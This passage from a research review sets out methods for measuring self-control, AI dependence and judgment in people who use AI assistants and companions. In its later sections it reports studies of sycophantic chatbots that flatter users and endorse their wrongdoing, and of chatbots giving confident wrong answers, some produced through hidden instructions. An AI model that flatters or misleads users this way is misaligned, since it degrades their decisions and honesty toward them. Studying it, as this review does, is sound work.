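| Self-report questionnaire and executive function task | 0.10 |
| Self-report questionnaire and delay task | 0.15 |
| Informant questionnaire and executive function task | 0.14 |
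| Informant questionnaire and delay task | 0.21 |

Duckworth and Kern did not correct for the measures' unreliability, so the true correlations are probably somewhat higher. They concluded that self-control is a coherent trait with several dimensions. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that it lacks coherence and pointed out that psychologists have used correlations of the same size both to defend a trait and to reject it.

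Publication bias may have inflated even the correlation of 0.10 between self-reports and executive function tasks. To avoid this bias, Saunders, Milyavskaya and colleagues analyzed all five relevant datasets they knew of from their own laboratory, with 2,641 people in total, in *Reported self-control is not meaningfully associated with inhibition-related executive function* (2018). Participants did a Stroop or flanker task and filled in the Self-Control Scale, probably the most common questionnaire in the field. Its items include "I am good at resisting temptation" and "I am lazy."

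The correlation between the questionnaire and the slowing caused by conflict was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.11. Correcting for unreliability left every correlation below 0.1 in size. Saunders and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot apply findings about one measure to the other, though they do not conclude that either is invalid. Poor Stroop scores among heavy chatbot users, for example, would not show that those users were bad at resisting temptation.

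Wennerhold and Friese, in *Why Self-Report Measures of Self-Control and Inhibition Tasks Do Not Substantially Correlate*, argue that nobody should have expected a high correlation between the two kinds of measure. People try their best on a task, whereas on the Self-Control Scale they report what they are typically like. Their answers also sum up many occasions, while their performance on a task reflects only one. And a task may involve only one kind of impulse, such as reading a word, when people may be good at resisting some temptations and bad at resisting others. Wennerhold and Friese note that almost anyone can eat an apple instead of a chocolate bar once. Health and wealth seem to depend on what people do most of the time.

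Similarly, the manager could surely write a condolence note herself with a researcher watching, but her self-control is a matter of whether she does so on an ordinary day.

Delay tasks look more like real temptation, and some are fairly reliable, but they have not predicted behavior well. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, Arfer and Luhmann (2017) gave 181 people several tests in which they chose between hypothetical sums of money at different times. Scores were fairly stable over a month but barely predicted ten behaviors, including tobacco use, flossing and late credit-card payments. In a second study, of 7,127 people in a long-running US survey, scores on another such test were significantly related to behavior but predicted it poorly.

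### Do questionnaires have an unfair advantage?

Eisenberg and colleagues compared questionnaires with outcomes that people also reported themselves. Someone who likes to make a good impression may understate both her impulsiveness and her drinking, which would create a correlation between the two reports even if impulsiveness and drinking were unrelated. This bias would not raise the correlation between task scores and reported drinking, because wanting to look good does not make people press a key faster.

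The correlation of 0.48 between self-reports and informant reports is hard to attribute to vanity, since a teacher has no stake in making a pupil look disciplined. Duckworth and Kern also cite research in which questionnaire scores predicted how long people lived, which they could not have misreported.

A deeper problem is that people may infer their personality from their behavior. Eisenberg and colleagues give the example "I drink heavily, therefore I am impulsive." If people reason this way, a questionnaire indirectly measures their drinking, not a trait that causes it. In studies of AI use, this could produce a false alarm. A manager who notices that the assistant now writes all her emails may decide that she must be lazy and score lower on the Self-Control Scale, even though her behavior away from the assistant hasn't changed.

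People also judge themselves against those around them. To decide whether she is lazy, the manager probably compares how hard she works with how hard her colleagues work. If everyone in the office starts using assistants and gives up on hard tasks sooner, she may still think of herself as average. This makes questionnaires risky for comparing companies or countries, or for tracking a whole population over years. This problem matters less in a randomized trial where both groups work in similar surroundings.

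It is also unclear what a high score reflects. Wennerhold and Friese cite growing evidence that people with high scores do well largely because of good habits rather than effortful resistance. In *Beyond resistance*, Wenzel et al. (2026) also question the common view that these people are unusually disciplined at resisting temptation. Someone with a high score may never have installed a companion app, and that would reveal little about how she would cope with one.

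In AI research, a general self-control questionnaire is probably most useful when given before people start using an assistant or companion, to see who later develops problems. It is less suited to measuring change because, like the impulsivity scales discussed earlier, it was designed to produce stable answers.

### Scales of AI dependence

Some researchers have written questionnaires about AI use itself. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of what they call problematic AI use, found through a July 2025 search. Twenty of the studies sampled college or university students, and 17 took place in China. Almost all relied on surveys, and five were designed to validate a new scale.

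| Scale | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Symptoms based on the psychiatric criteria for internet gaming disorder |
| LLM Dependence Scale | "Functional" dependence (trust in the model's output) and "existential" dependence (withdrawal, tolerance and impaired functioning) |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | Dependence, with items from earlier technology scales and from interviews |
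| Dependence on AI scale | Feelings of vulnerability, worry about performance, keeping up an image, seeking approval and fear of becoming obsolete |
| A scale of reliance in schoolwork | Over-reliance in reading, writing and arithmetic |

Other researchers in the review adapted scales designed for smartphones, social media or computers, often by changing the name of the technology. One study of the companion app Replika used seven items from a fast-food addiction scale.

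The number of scales is still growing. Chen, Wang and colleagues drew on interviews and theories of problematic internet use to develop one for Chinese college students. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) developed another for Chinese undergraduates (*Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*), and Goh (2025) developed one in Singapore (*Generative artificial intelligence dependency*). Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026) translated an existing scale into Turkish (*Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*).

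To validate such a scale, researchers typically survey several hundred students online. They use factor analysis on some students' answers to find which items belong together, then check whether the same groups appear in the other students' answers. They may also check that scores correlate with related measures, such as loneliness or another addiction scale. These checks can show that people answer the items consistently, but not that people with high scores use AI more than they want to or that AI has harmed them.

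Dagnino and colleagues describe a scale whose items give reason to doubt that it measures only self-control. They include "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information." Only the first clearly concerns self-control. The second is about attachment, and people might agree with the third because ChatGPT is a good search tool. When researchers add up all three, a lonely person who talks to ChatGPT every night and a librarian who finds it efficient can get the same score.

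Dagnino and colleagues also found that the scales' labels often do not match their items. The "functional dependence" part of the LLM Dependence Scale mostly measures trust in the model's output. Different studies have used the Dependence on AI scale with different definitions of dependence. Most of the scales take their criteria from gambling, gaming or social media, and this presupposes that problematic AI use has the same structure. Researchers still need to find out whether it does.

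### Is heavy use being mistaken for addiction?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, counted at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modeled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and impaired functioning before calling a behavior addictive. They found no such evidence for chatbots, and they warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

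The manager thinks about her AI assistant often because she is planning how to use it for next month's budget (preoccupation). She uses it more than she did a year ago because it can now do more (tolerance). During an outage she is irritable and works late (withdrawal). These would be worrying signs if she were using alcohol. But she has never tried or wanted to cut down, and she leaves work earlier than she used to. She may be losing skills, which is a different harm, but none of this shows that she has lost control over her use.

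Older research on social media has the same difficulty. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) notes that the dominant questionnaires use substance-use criteria and add the answers into a single score. Researchers use that score to classify people as pathological users and to estimate how common the problem is. If some items measure enthusiasm, those estimates will be too high.

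UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes research presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, which found that some people do develop addictive patterns of chatbot use that affect their daily lives. The criticism applies to scales that cannot distinguish these people from contented heavy users. A better scale would have separate scores for failed attempts to cut down, for harm the person attributes to the chatbot, and for simple reliance. Its designers could then check the answers against records of use and what a partner or colleague has noticed.

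### Comparing what people plan with what they do

Researchers can also let people set their own standard and see whether they meet it. Arfer and Luhmann explain why this is closer to self-control than a general preference for immediate rewards. Someone who always says he would rather watch television than exercise is impatient, but he is doing what he wants. He has a self-control problem if he says on Monday that he would rather exercise on Friday, then changes his mind when Friday comes.

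To apply this to a companion, a researcher could ask a user how long she would ideally talk to it each evening and how long she expects to, then record how long she actually does. Suppose she answers 20 and 35 minutes, and the record shows 50. She is using the companion for 30 minutes more than she would like, but she expected only 15 of those extra minutes, so she is only partly aware of the problem.

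One evening's gap means little, since it may have arisen because a friend canceled dinner. The gap is also a difference between two numbers, and such scores are often unreliable. Suppose people's true average gaps have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and each person's gap varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. A single day's gap would then rank people with a reliability of only 0.12. Averaging over 21 days would raise the reliability to 0.75 if the daily variations are independent.

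The gap has other weaknesses as a measure. Stating a plan may help people keep it, so the measurement could reduce the problem it is meant to detect. People may also name a virtuous ideal because they think the researcher wants to hear it. Researchers can reduce this second problem by testing what people will give up to meet their ideal.

### How economists measured this for phones

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song combined several such measures in a randomized experiment. About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their phone use. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

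A randomly chosen group of participants could set daily time limits on each app, starting the next day, and were not paid to use them. A person who expects to make the choices she wants tomorrow has no reason to restrict them today, so setting a limit low enough to constrain her use is evidence that she expects to lack self-control. Over 12 weeks, being able to set limits reduced use of these apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

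The researchers also offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than others while the payments lasted. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes a day less, which suggests that part of ordinary use is habit.

Before the payments began, participants chose between the bonus and various fixed sums. Their choices can show whether they want to use the apps less. Suppose a user expects to spend 60 hours on the apps over three weeks without a bonus, and 40 hours if she earns $2.50 for each hour below 60. She would earn $50 for giving up 20 hours. The hours she gives up range in value from almost nothing to almost $2.50, because she would keep any hour worth more than that to her. On average they are worth about $1.25 each, or $25 in total. If she has no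 wish to cut down, the bonus is therefore worth about $25 to her. If she prefers it to a guaranteed $40, the extra $15 is roughly what she would pay for a push to use the apps less.

The participants also predicted their own use, and on average they slightly underestimated it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used these results in an economic model to estimate that self-control problems caused 31% of use. In the model, people are tempted to use the apps now, would rather not be tempted, and may not fully foresee the temptation.

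The 31% estimate depends more on the model than the estimated effects of the limits and payments do. The model assumes that what people want when they plan ahead is what counts. That is usually reasonable, but people may plan badly. A lonely user who resolves on Sunday to talk to her AI companion for only 20 minutes a day may have forgotten how much the conversations help on a bad evening.

### Could the method work for chatbots?

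As of December 2026, no published study seems to have applied the full method to chatbots. It should transfer fairly easily to companions, because time is a reasonable measure of how much people use them. A researcher could ask users to state their ideal and expected minutes each week, offer limits to a randomly chosen group, and charge a small price for the limits so that users don't accept them just to be polite.

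Self-control is harder to measure with assistants. The manager can request an entire report in ten seconds, and an agent can then work for hours while she does something else, so counting minutes would miss most of what she delegates. It would be better to ask her at the start of the week which tasks she wants to do herself, such as the condolence note and the first draft of a staff review, and count how many she gives to the assistant anyway. This measure would also detect some of the reluctance to try that an ordinary writing test misses.

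A limit for the manager has to be similarly narrow. She might refuse a complete block because her job depends on the assistant, so her refusal would not be evidence about her self-control. But she might gladly accept a setting that withholds a draft of a condolence note until she has written a paragraph herself. Regularly overriding that setting and regretting it would be better evidence of a problem than a high score on the item "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT."

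Users can easily get around limits on one chatbot by opening another in a new tab. Researchers who record the use of only one product could therefore mistake switching for restraint. People who do not realize they have a problem will see no need for limits, so low demand for limits does not show that few people have a problem.

### Choosing a measure

The measures differ in how well they suit each kind of AI and in how quickly they could show any harm from AI use.

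| Measure | For assistants | For companions | Could it move within months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks | Poor | Poor | Yes, but practice and fatigue also move scores |
| General self-control questionnaire | Useful before use begins | Useful before use begins | Probably only a little |
| Ratings by someone who knows the user | Useful if a colleague sees the work | Useful if the rater sees the user's daily life | Plausibly, if the change is visible |
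| AI dependence scale | Weak, because useful reliance can raise the score | Better, if loss of control has its own score | Yes, but so could the user's opinion of AI |
| Planned and actual use | Tasks the user meant to do herself | Minutes a day | Yes, from week to week |
| Demand for limits | Limits on chosen tasks | Limits on time | Yes, but awareness also affects it |

For companions, the most promising approach combines the gap between planned and actual time with a few questions about failed attempts to cut down and their consequences. Dependence scales are much easier to administer, and some trials lasting weeks have used them, but a rise in the total score is hard to interpret unless researchers report which items rose. For assistants, the best measure seems to be the number of tasks that people meant to do themselves but gave to the assistant, though nobody has yet shown how reliably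 it ranks users.

People can close either version of the gap by giving up on their plans, and this problem becomes more serious over a long study. A user who once wanted to spend 20 minutes a day with her companion may, a year later, plan on two hours a day and keep to it exactly, which would make her gap zero. She might have learned what she enjoys, or she might have stopped believing she could cut back. Researchers should therefore record her original goal, compare her later use with both that goal and her current plan, and ask her why the goal changed.

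## How can judgment be measured when an AI gives advice?

Researchers can score self-control by comparing what people do with what they planned to do. Judgment needs a different standard, because someone can carry out a bad plan perfectly. Most studies use questions with correct answers. When people can consult an AI, a researcher also has to decide whether to measure how well they answer alone, how well they answer with the AI, or how well they tell its good advice from bad. Someone who does well on one measure may do badly on another.

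### Tests of unaided judgment

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, consists of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Researchers take a high score as a sign that someone checks their first thought before acting on it.

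The original CRT has only three problems, which limits its reliability. If each pair of problems correlates at 0.3, the standard formula gives a single-sitting reliability of 0.56 for three problems and 0.75 for seven. Many research participants have also seen the problems before. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) therefore used the CRT-2, which has four different problems and less arithmetic. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), which introduces another alternative, cites conflicting work on whether familiarity spoils the original.

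Critical-thinking tests are longer, and typically require people to judge whether a conclusion follows from a passage, identify what an argument assumes, or assess how strong a piece of evidence is. This is closer to what the manager does at work, but good readers have an advantage. The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery has six parts. Some test consistency, such as whether people make the same choice when a researcher describes the options as losses instead of gains. Others test whether people abandon a failing plan despite the money they have spent on it, and whether they can apply a decision rule correctly. Each part covers a narrow skill with fairly few questions, so the total should rank people better than any single part.

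Other tests ask people to choose between a safe sum and a gamble, or between money now and more money later. Palminteri and Chevallier (2018), in *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?*, discuss research on about 1,500 people in which risk tasks were less reliable over time than questionnaires and less closely related to how often people took real risks. The tasks may be poor instruments, or people's appetite for risk may change with their mood and the time of day, in which case averaging many sessions would help. Choices about delayed money are more stable over time but, as the previous section described, predict behavior poorly. Both kinds of choice also mostly reveal what people prefer, so a user who gambles less after a year with an AI assistant has not necessarily become a worse judge of gambles.

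Researchers measure calibration by comparing people's stated confidence with their accuracy. If the manager says she is 80% sure of each of 50 answers and gets 40 right, she is well calibrated at that level. If she gets 30 right, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Measuring this takes many questions, because even with 50, luck alone would typically move her accuracy by about six points.

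### When a chatbot can take the test

The problems and answers from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) have been online for years, so they are almost certainly in chatbots' training data. Writing new problems does not help much, since current models can solve those too, and anyone taking a test at home can paste them into a chatbot. If heavy AI users do this more often than other people, an online study could wrongly link heavy use to better judgment.

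*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calculates how much information about people's ability is lost when they copy a chatbot's answers. Suppose people who cannot solve a problem submit the chatbot's answer, which is right with probability *c*. Someone who could solve the problem alone with probability *F* will then get it right with probability *P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*, and her answer will give only 1 − *c*/*P* as much information about her ability as it would without the chatbot. If *F* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, *P* is 0.9 and this fraction is about 11%, so a researcher would need nine times as many problems to measure her ability as precisely. If the chatbot is always right, her answers give no information about her ability, however many problems she is set.

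For unassisted tests, the simplest remedy is a supervised room without phones. Where a test allows AI, its designers need to recheck what the model can do alone whenever the model changes. In about 700 simulated runs reported in the paper, a current model working alone overcame many of the usual ways of making a task hard. The people who wrote the paper are designing a test of this kind, so they have a stake in the approach, but the argument about copying does not depend on their product.

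### How far people move toward advice

The usual way to study advice has three steps. People answer a question, see the advice, and answer again. When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose the manager estimates that a project will take 20 days, the assistant estimates 30, and she changes her estimate to 26. The weight is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If her first estimate had also been 30, the formula would divide by zero. Similarly, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first choice between options already matches the advice, researchers cannot infer any reliance.

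The weight measures how far she moved toward the assistant's estimate, but not whether she should have moved that far. If her errors and the assistant's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is her error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. If she is typically off by 10 days and the assistant by 5, the best weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.8. At 0.6, she is giving the assistant's estimate too little weight. If a new model is typically off by only 2.5 days, the best weight rises to 0.94.

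When the question has a right answer and the advice may be wrong, researchers can distinguish overreliance, which is changing a right answer to match wrong advice, from underreliance, which is keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance this way, 20 of which had people decide in steps. They argue that neither trust questionnaires nor simple counts of agreement show whether people rely on AI appropriately, because someone can trust a system highly without ever assessing its advice.

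Asking people for a first answer makes them think before they see the advice, which they may not do at home. A study with this design could therefore miss the habit of asking the AI before thinking at all, which is the habit that worries people most.

### Telling right advice from wrong advice

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two things that agreement mixes together. One is how well someone tells right advice from wrong advice. The other is how willing she is to follow advice of any kind. The measure of the first is d-prime:

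d-prime = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who follows right advice 95% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time has a d-prime of 1.64 − 0.84, or about 0.8. Someone who follows right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time has a d-prime of 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5. The second person follows a little less of the right advice but is much better at spotting wrong advice. A d-prime of zero means a person follows wrong advice as often as right advice.

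Whether the second person also makes better decisions depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose both people choose between two options, and we look only at cases where the AI disagrees with their first answer. They then get the correct answer by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | Follows 95% of right and 80% of wrong advice | Follows 90% of right and 40% of wrong advice | Always follows |
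|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% correct | 78% correct | 60% correct |
| 89% | 87% correct | 87% correct | 89% correct |
| 95% | 91% correct | 89% correct | 95% correct |

When the AI is right in more than about 89% of disagreements, the person who is worse at telling good advice from bad makes better decisions than the other person, and someone who always follows the AI does better than both.

This is why more agreement with AI is not itself evidence of decline. If the manager accepted 70% of her assistant's suggestions in 2024 and accepts 95% now, she may have stopped checking, or she may have noticed that the assistant improved. People can also agree too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including medical images, deepfakes and news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched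 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They were poor at telling good advice from bad (a d-prime of about 0.4), and they also switched too rarely. They ended up right in about 52% of disagreements, and would have been right in about 62% if they had always switched.

### Fixed models and planted errors

Researchers can keep improvements in the AI from distorting a long study by giving everyone the same fixed model, as Ru suggests, or the same prepared advice with errors in known places. Without planted errors, a good model may make too few mistakes to study. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, a person who answers 50 questions will see about one error.

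Planting errors can distort the measurement, because people who are used to a model that is nearly always right may reasonably follow it in a study where it is often wrong. Their score would then reflect a sensible habit in an unusual environment. It seems better to plant only a few errors that an attentive person could catch, such as the promise in an email that the company cannot keep. But with few errors, each person's score is imprecise. If someone follows wrong advice half the time, her observed rate on ten planted errors will typically be off by 16 percentage points. That is precise enough for comparing large groups, but not for deciding whether she has changed.

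A fixed model also becomes outdated. The psychologist Matthias Stadler said in Refractor's *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?* that chatbots are obsolete by the time rigorous research on them appears. Testing people with an old model can still show whether they have become worse at catching its errors, but newer models may make errors that are harder to notice.

### "Cognitive surrender"

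*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people each answered seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), and most could open a chat with GPT-4o beside the problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation.

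In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a laboratory. Those without AI got 46% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half the problems. When they did, they followed correct answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80% of the time.

One later experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. Another paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. The table shows how often people followed the advice after opening the chat, and the d-prime calculated from those group rates.

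| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 67% | 72% | −0.1 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.2 |

Payment and feedback together made people much better at telling right advice from wrong, and they still followed nearly all the right advice. So at least part of the "surrender" was a choice about effort or a mistaken belief about the chatbot, not an inability to check. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback mattered more.

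The 80% figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was one that people are tempted to give even without AI. More than half of the answers from people without AI were also wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better estimate of the bad advice's effect. That fall is averaged over all problems, including those on which people never opened the chat. If an unopened chat had no effect, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on problems where people consulted the chat, and right advice raised it by about 46.

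Confidence is also hard to interpret. People with AI reported 77% confidence on average, compared with 65% for those without it. They were also right slightly more often overall, about 51% of the time, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with 19 or 20 for people without AI. If the chatbot had always been correct, the same confidence would have exceeded their accuracy by only about six points. More troublingly, people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

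People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less. These patterns help suggest which users are most vulnerable, but the experiment produced too little data on each person to classify individuals. The average participant in the first experiment saw fewer than two pieces of wrong advice, because there were only seven problems, half the AI's answers were wrong, and participants opened the chat about half the time. Shaw and Nave describe their results as a snapshot. They measured the momentary effect of a faulty adviser and did not test whether using one leaves people worse at reasoning later.

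### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

Judgment includes recognizing when one does not know enough to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online and a model that almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

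In the first of five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could ask it. In the second, where the researchers prepared the AI's wrong answers in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment that recorded confidence, people without AI were right 28% of the time and reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100, while people with AI were right 10% of the time and reported 76. Charging 10 cents for each wrong answer and paying 10 cents for each right one made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unasked, and the effect was about the same.

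Because the advice was almost always wrong, the experiments show how people respond to a bad adviser but not whether they can tell a bad one from a good one. In ordinary life, people who ask a chatbot about a film are often right to accept its answer. When the researchers tried three newer models, all of them failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Each person took part in only one session, so the experiments measured only momentary effects.

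### Advice that takes the user's side

A sycophantic AI excessively agrees with its users, flatters them or affirms what they have done. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

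They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in such a post and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight turns. Afterward, those who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had used the other model. They were also about half a point (about 10%) less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, this willingness was 28% and 21% lower among participants whose behavior was affirmed.

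These experiments compared an AI that takes the user's side with one that disapproves. They included no neutral AI and no group without AI, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. So the sycophantic model may have made people less willing to apologize than they would have been without AI, or the critical model may have made them more willing. The experiments also measured only intentions right after one interaction, so they do not show that anyone failed to apologize or that the change lasted until the next day.

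Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without AI. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to their decision. The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic, and gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. On questions with correct answers, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper had expected the AI to push people's decisions apart.

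The two sets of results are compatible. Sycophancy did make a difference in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where the more sycophantic AI brought people together less than the ordinary one did. But even biased advice can contain useful facts, and people may discount the flattery. Both seem more likely to help with an investment than with a quarrel, where the AI has heard only one side. Again, the experiment measured decisions made immediately after the advice.

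To find a lasting effect, researchers would have to expose people to the AI repeatedly and test them later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a study with part of this design. For three weeks, participants talked every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had no AI conversations. The study mainly examines how people feel about their relationships, so researchers would need a further test to show whether participants had become worse at judging who was at fault. Whether people solve fewer problems or give up sooner once the AI is gone is a separate question.

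### Decisions without an answer key

People also ask AI whether to leave a job or a marriage, and many act on the answer. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Nobody can mark such decisions right or wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann avoid this problem by checking whether people with opposite leanings move closer together or further apart, but moving closer together is not always an improvement. If a generous person and a selfish one start giving the same amount, they have not necessarily both become wiser.

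Asking users about the advice isn't enough to measure their judgment. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Researchers can use several substitutes for an answer key, but all have flaws.

Suppose the manager asks an AI whether to take a better-paid job in another city, and then takes it. Six months later, a researcher could ask whether she regrets it. Regret depends partly on luck, because a sound decision can turn out badly, but luck should balance out between the groups in a randomized trial. A harder problem is that the AI may reduce her regret by repeatedly assuring her she was right, without improving her decisions. Regret is therefore a poor measure of harm from sycophancy in particular.

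Reversals are easier to verify. A user who took a new job, for example, might resign within weeks and ask for her old one back. But people may stick with a bad decision because reversing it is too difficult or expensive, and changing course after a mistake can itself be good judgment. A count of reversals should at least separate decisions that are easy to reverse, such as purchases, from those that are hard to reverse.

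A friend or sibling could rate whether she considered the alternatives and listened to the people her decision affected. They usually haven't heard the AI's reassurance, which is an advantage over asking her, but they may have their own interests. A brother who wanted her to stay nearby will probably think she chose badly. It would help to ask two people who are likely to disagree, and to ask about specific things she did instead of whether the decision was wise.

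The most promising substitute is probably her own goals, if she states them before she consults the AI. She might write that living near her father matters most to her and that salary matters little. If she then takes a distant job mainly for the money, the researcher can ask her about the inconsistency. She may have realized during the conversation that she cares more about money than she had admitted, which would be a good result of advice. Or the AI may have supplied reasons for what she was tempted to do. A few months later, the researcher can ask her to rank her goals again, without the AI, to see whether the change has lasted. This would be weak evidence for one person, but a study that randomly assigned a few hundred people to different kinds of advice could show whether one kind leads to more decisions that their stated goals don't support. Chat records may later add signs of poor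 judgment, but researchers need to record the goals before the conversation, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them after the AI has helped to explain the choice.

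## How can researchers tell that a person or a group has changed?

A test that ranks people well may be poor at detecting change in them after a year of using AI. A change score contains random error from both tests. The second test also never measures quite the same thing as the first, because people remember the questions or now judge themselves by different standards. Change is much easier to detect in a group than in one person, since random errors mostly cancel out in an average.

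### Does low reliability matter in a randomized trial?

Hedge and colleagues write that their results do not rule out using unreliable tasks to compare groups. But Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives a formula in which low reliability shrinks the difference between groups:

observed d = true d × √reliability

Suppose an AI assistant lowers people's judgment by 0.20 standard deviations of their true ability. On a test with a reliability of 0.45, about average for the laboratory tasks described earlier, researchers should expect an observed d of only 0.13.

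The two positions are compatible because low reliability can come either from random error or from people truly differing very little. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains that random error also lowers power, a study's chance of detecting a real effect. Small true differences between people raise power, as in the earlier example of two tasks that slow people by 60 ms.

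Suppose heavy use of an assistant adds 5 ms to the average Stroop cost, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this.

| True standard deviation between people | Standard error of measurement | Reliability | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 15 ms | 0.64 | about 390 |
| 10 ms | 15 ms | 0.31 | about 200 |
| 20 ms | 30 ms | 0.31 | about 820 |

The two tasks with a reliability of 0.31 rank people equally badly, but the noisy task needs four times as many participants as the task on which people hardly differ. *Unreliable Yet Still Replicable* (De Schryver, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern. In its calculations, power rose with reliability when the true spread between people was held constant, but fell as reliability rose when the error was held constant.

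A small spread in people's scores makes a change easier to detect only if AI use moves those scores by as many raw units, such as milliseconds, as it would move more widely spread scores. It may move them less. If people score alike because a test is too easy, someone whose judgment has worsened may still answer nearly everything correctly.

### How many people does a trial need?

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for comparing two equal groups. At the usual threshold for significance and 80% power, it reduces to:

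people per group = 15.7 ÷ (observed d)²

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by testing everyone before the trial and adjusting for the result. They compare each person's final score with the score predicted by their first, so that existing differences between people no longer count as noise. The adjustment multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and final scores. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed by a quarter, and 0.7 reduces it by about half. In 20 health trials, Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50, with weaker correlations over longer intervals.

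The table shows the numbers for a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations. The last column is based on an assumed correlation of 0.85 between people's true scores before and after the trial.

| Reliability of the test | Expected observed d | People per group, no baseline | People per group, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | about 390 | about 110 |
| 0.80 | 0.18 | about 490 | about 260 |
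| 0.45 | 0.13 | about 870 | about 740 |

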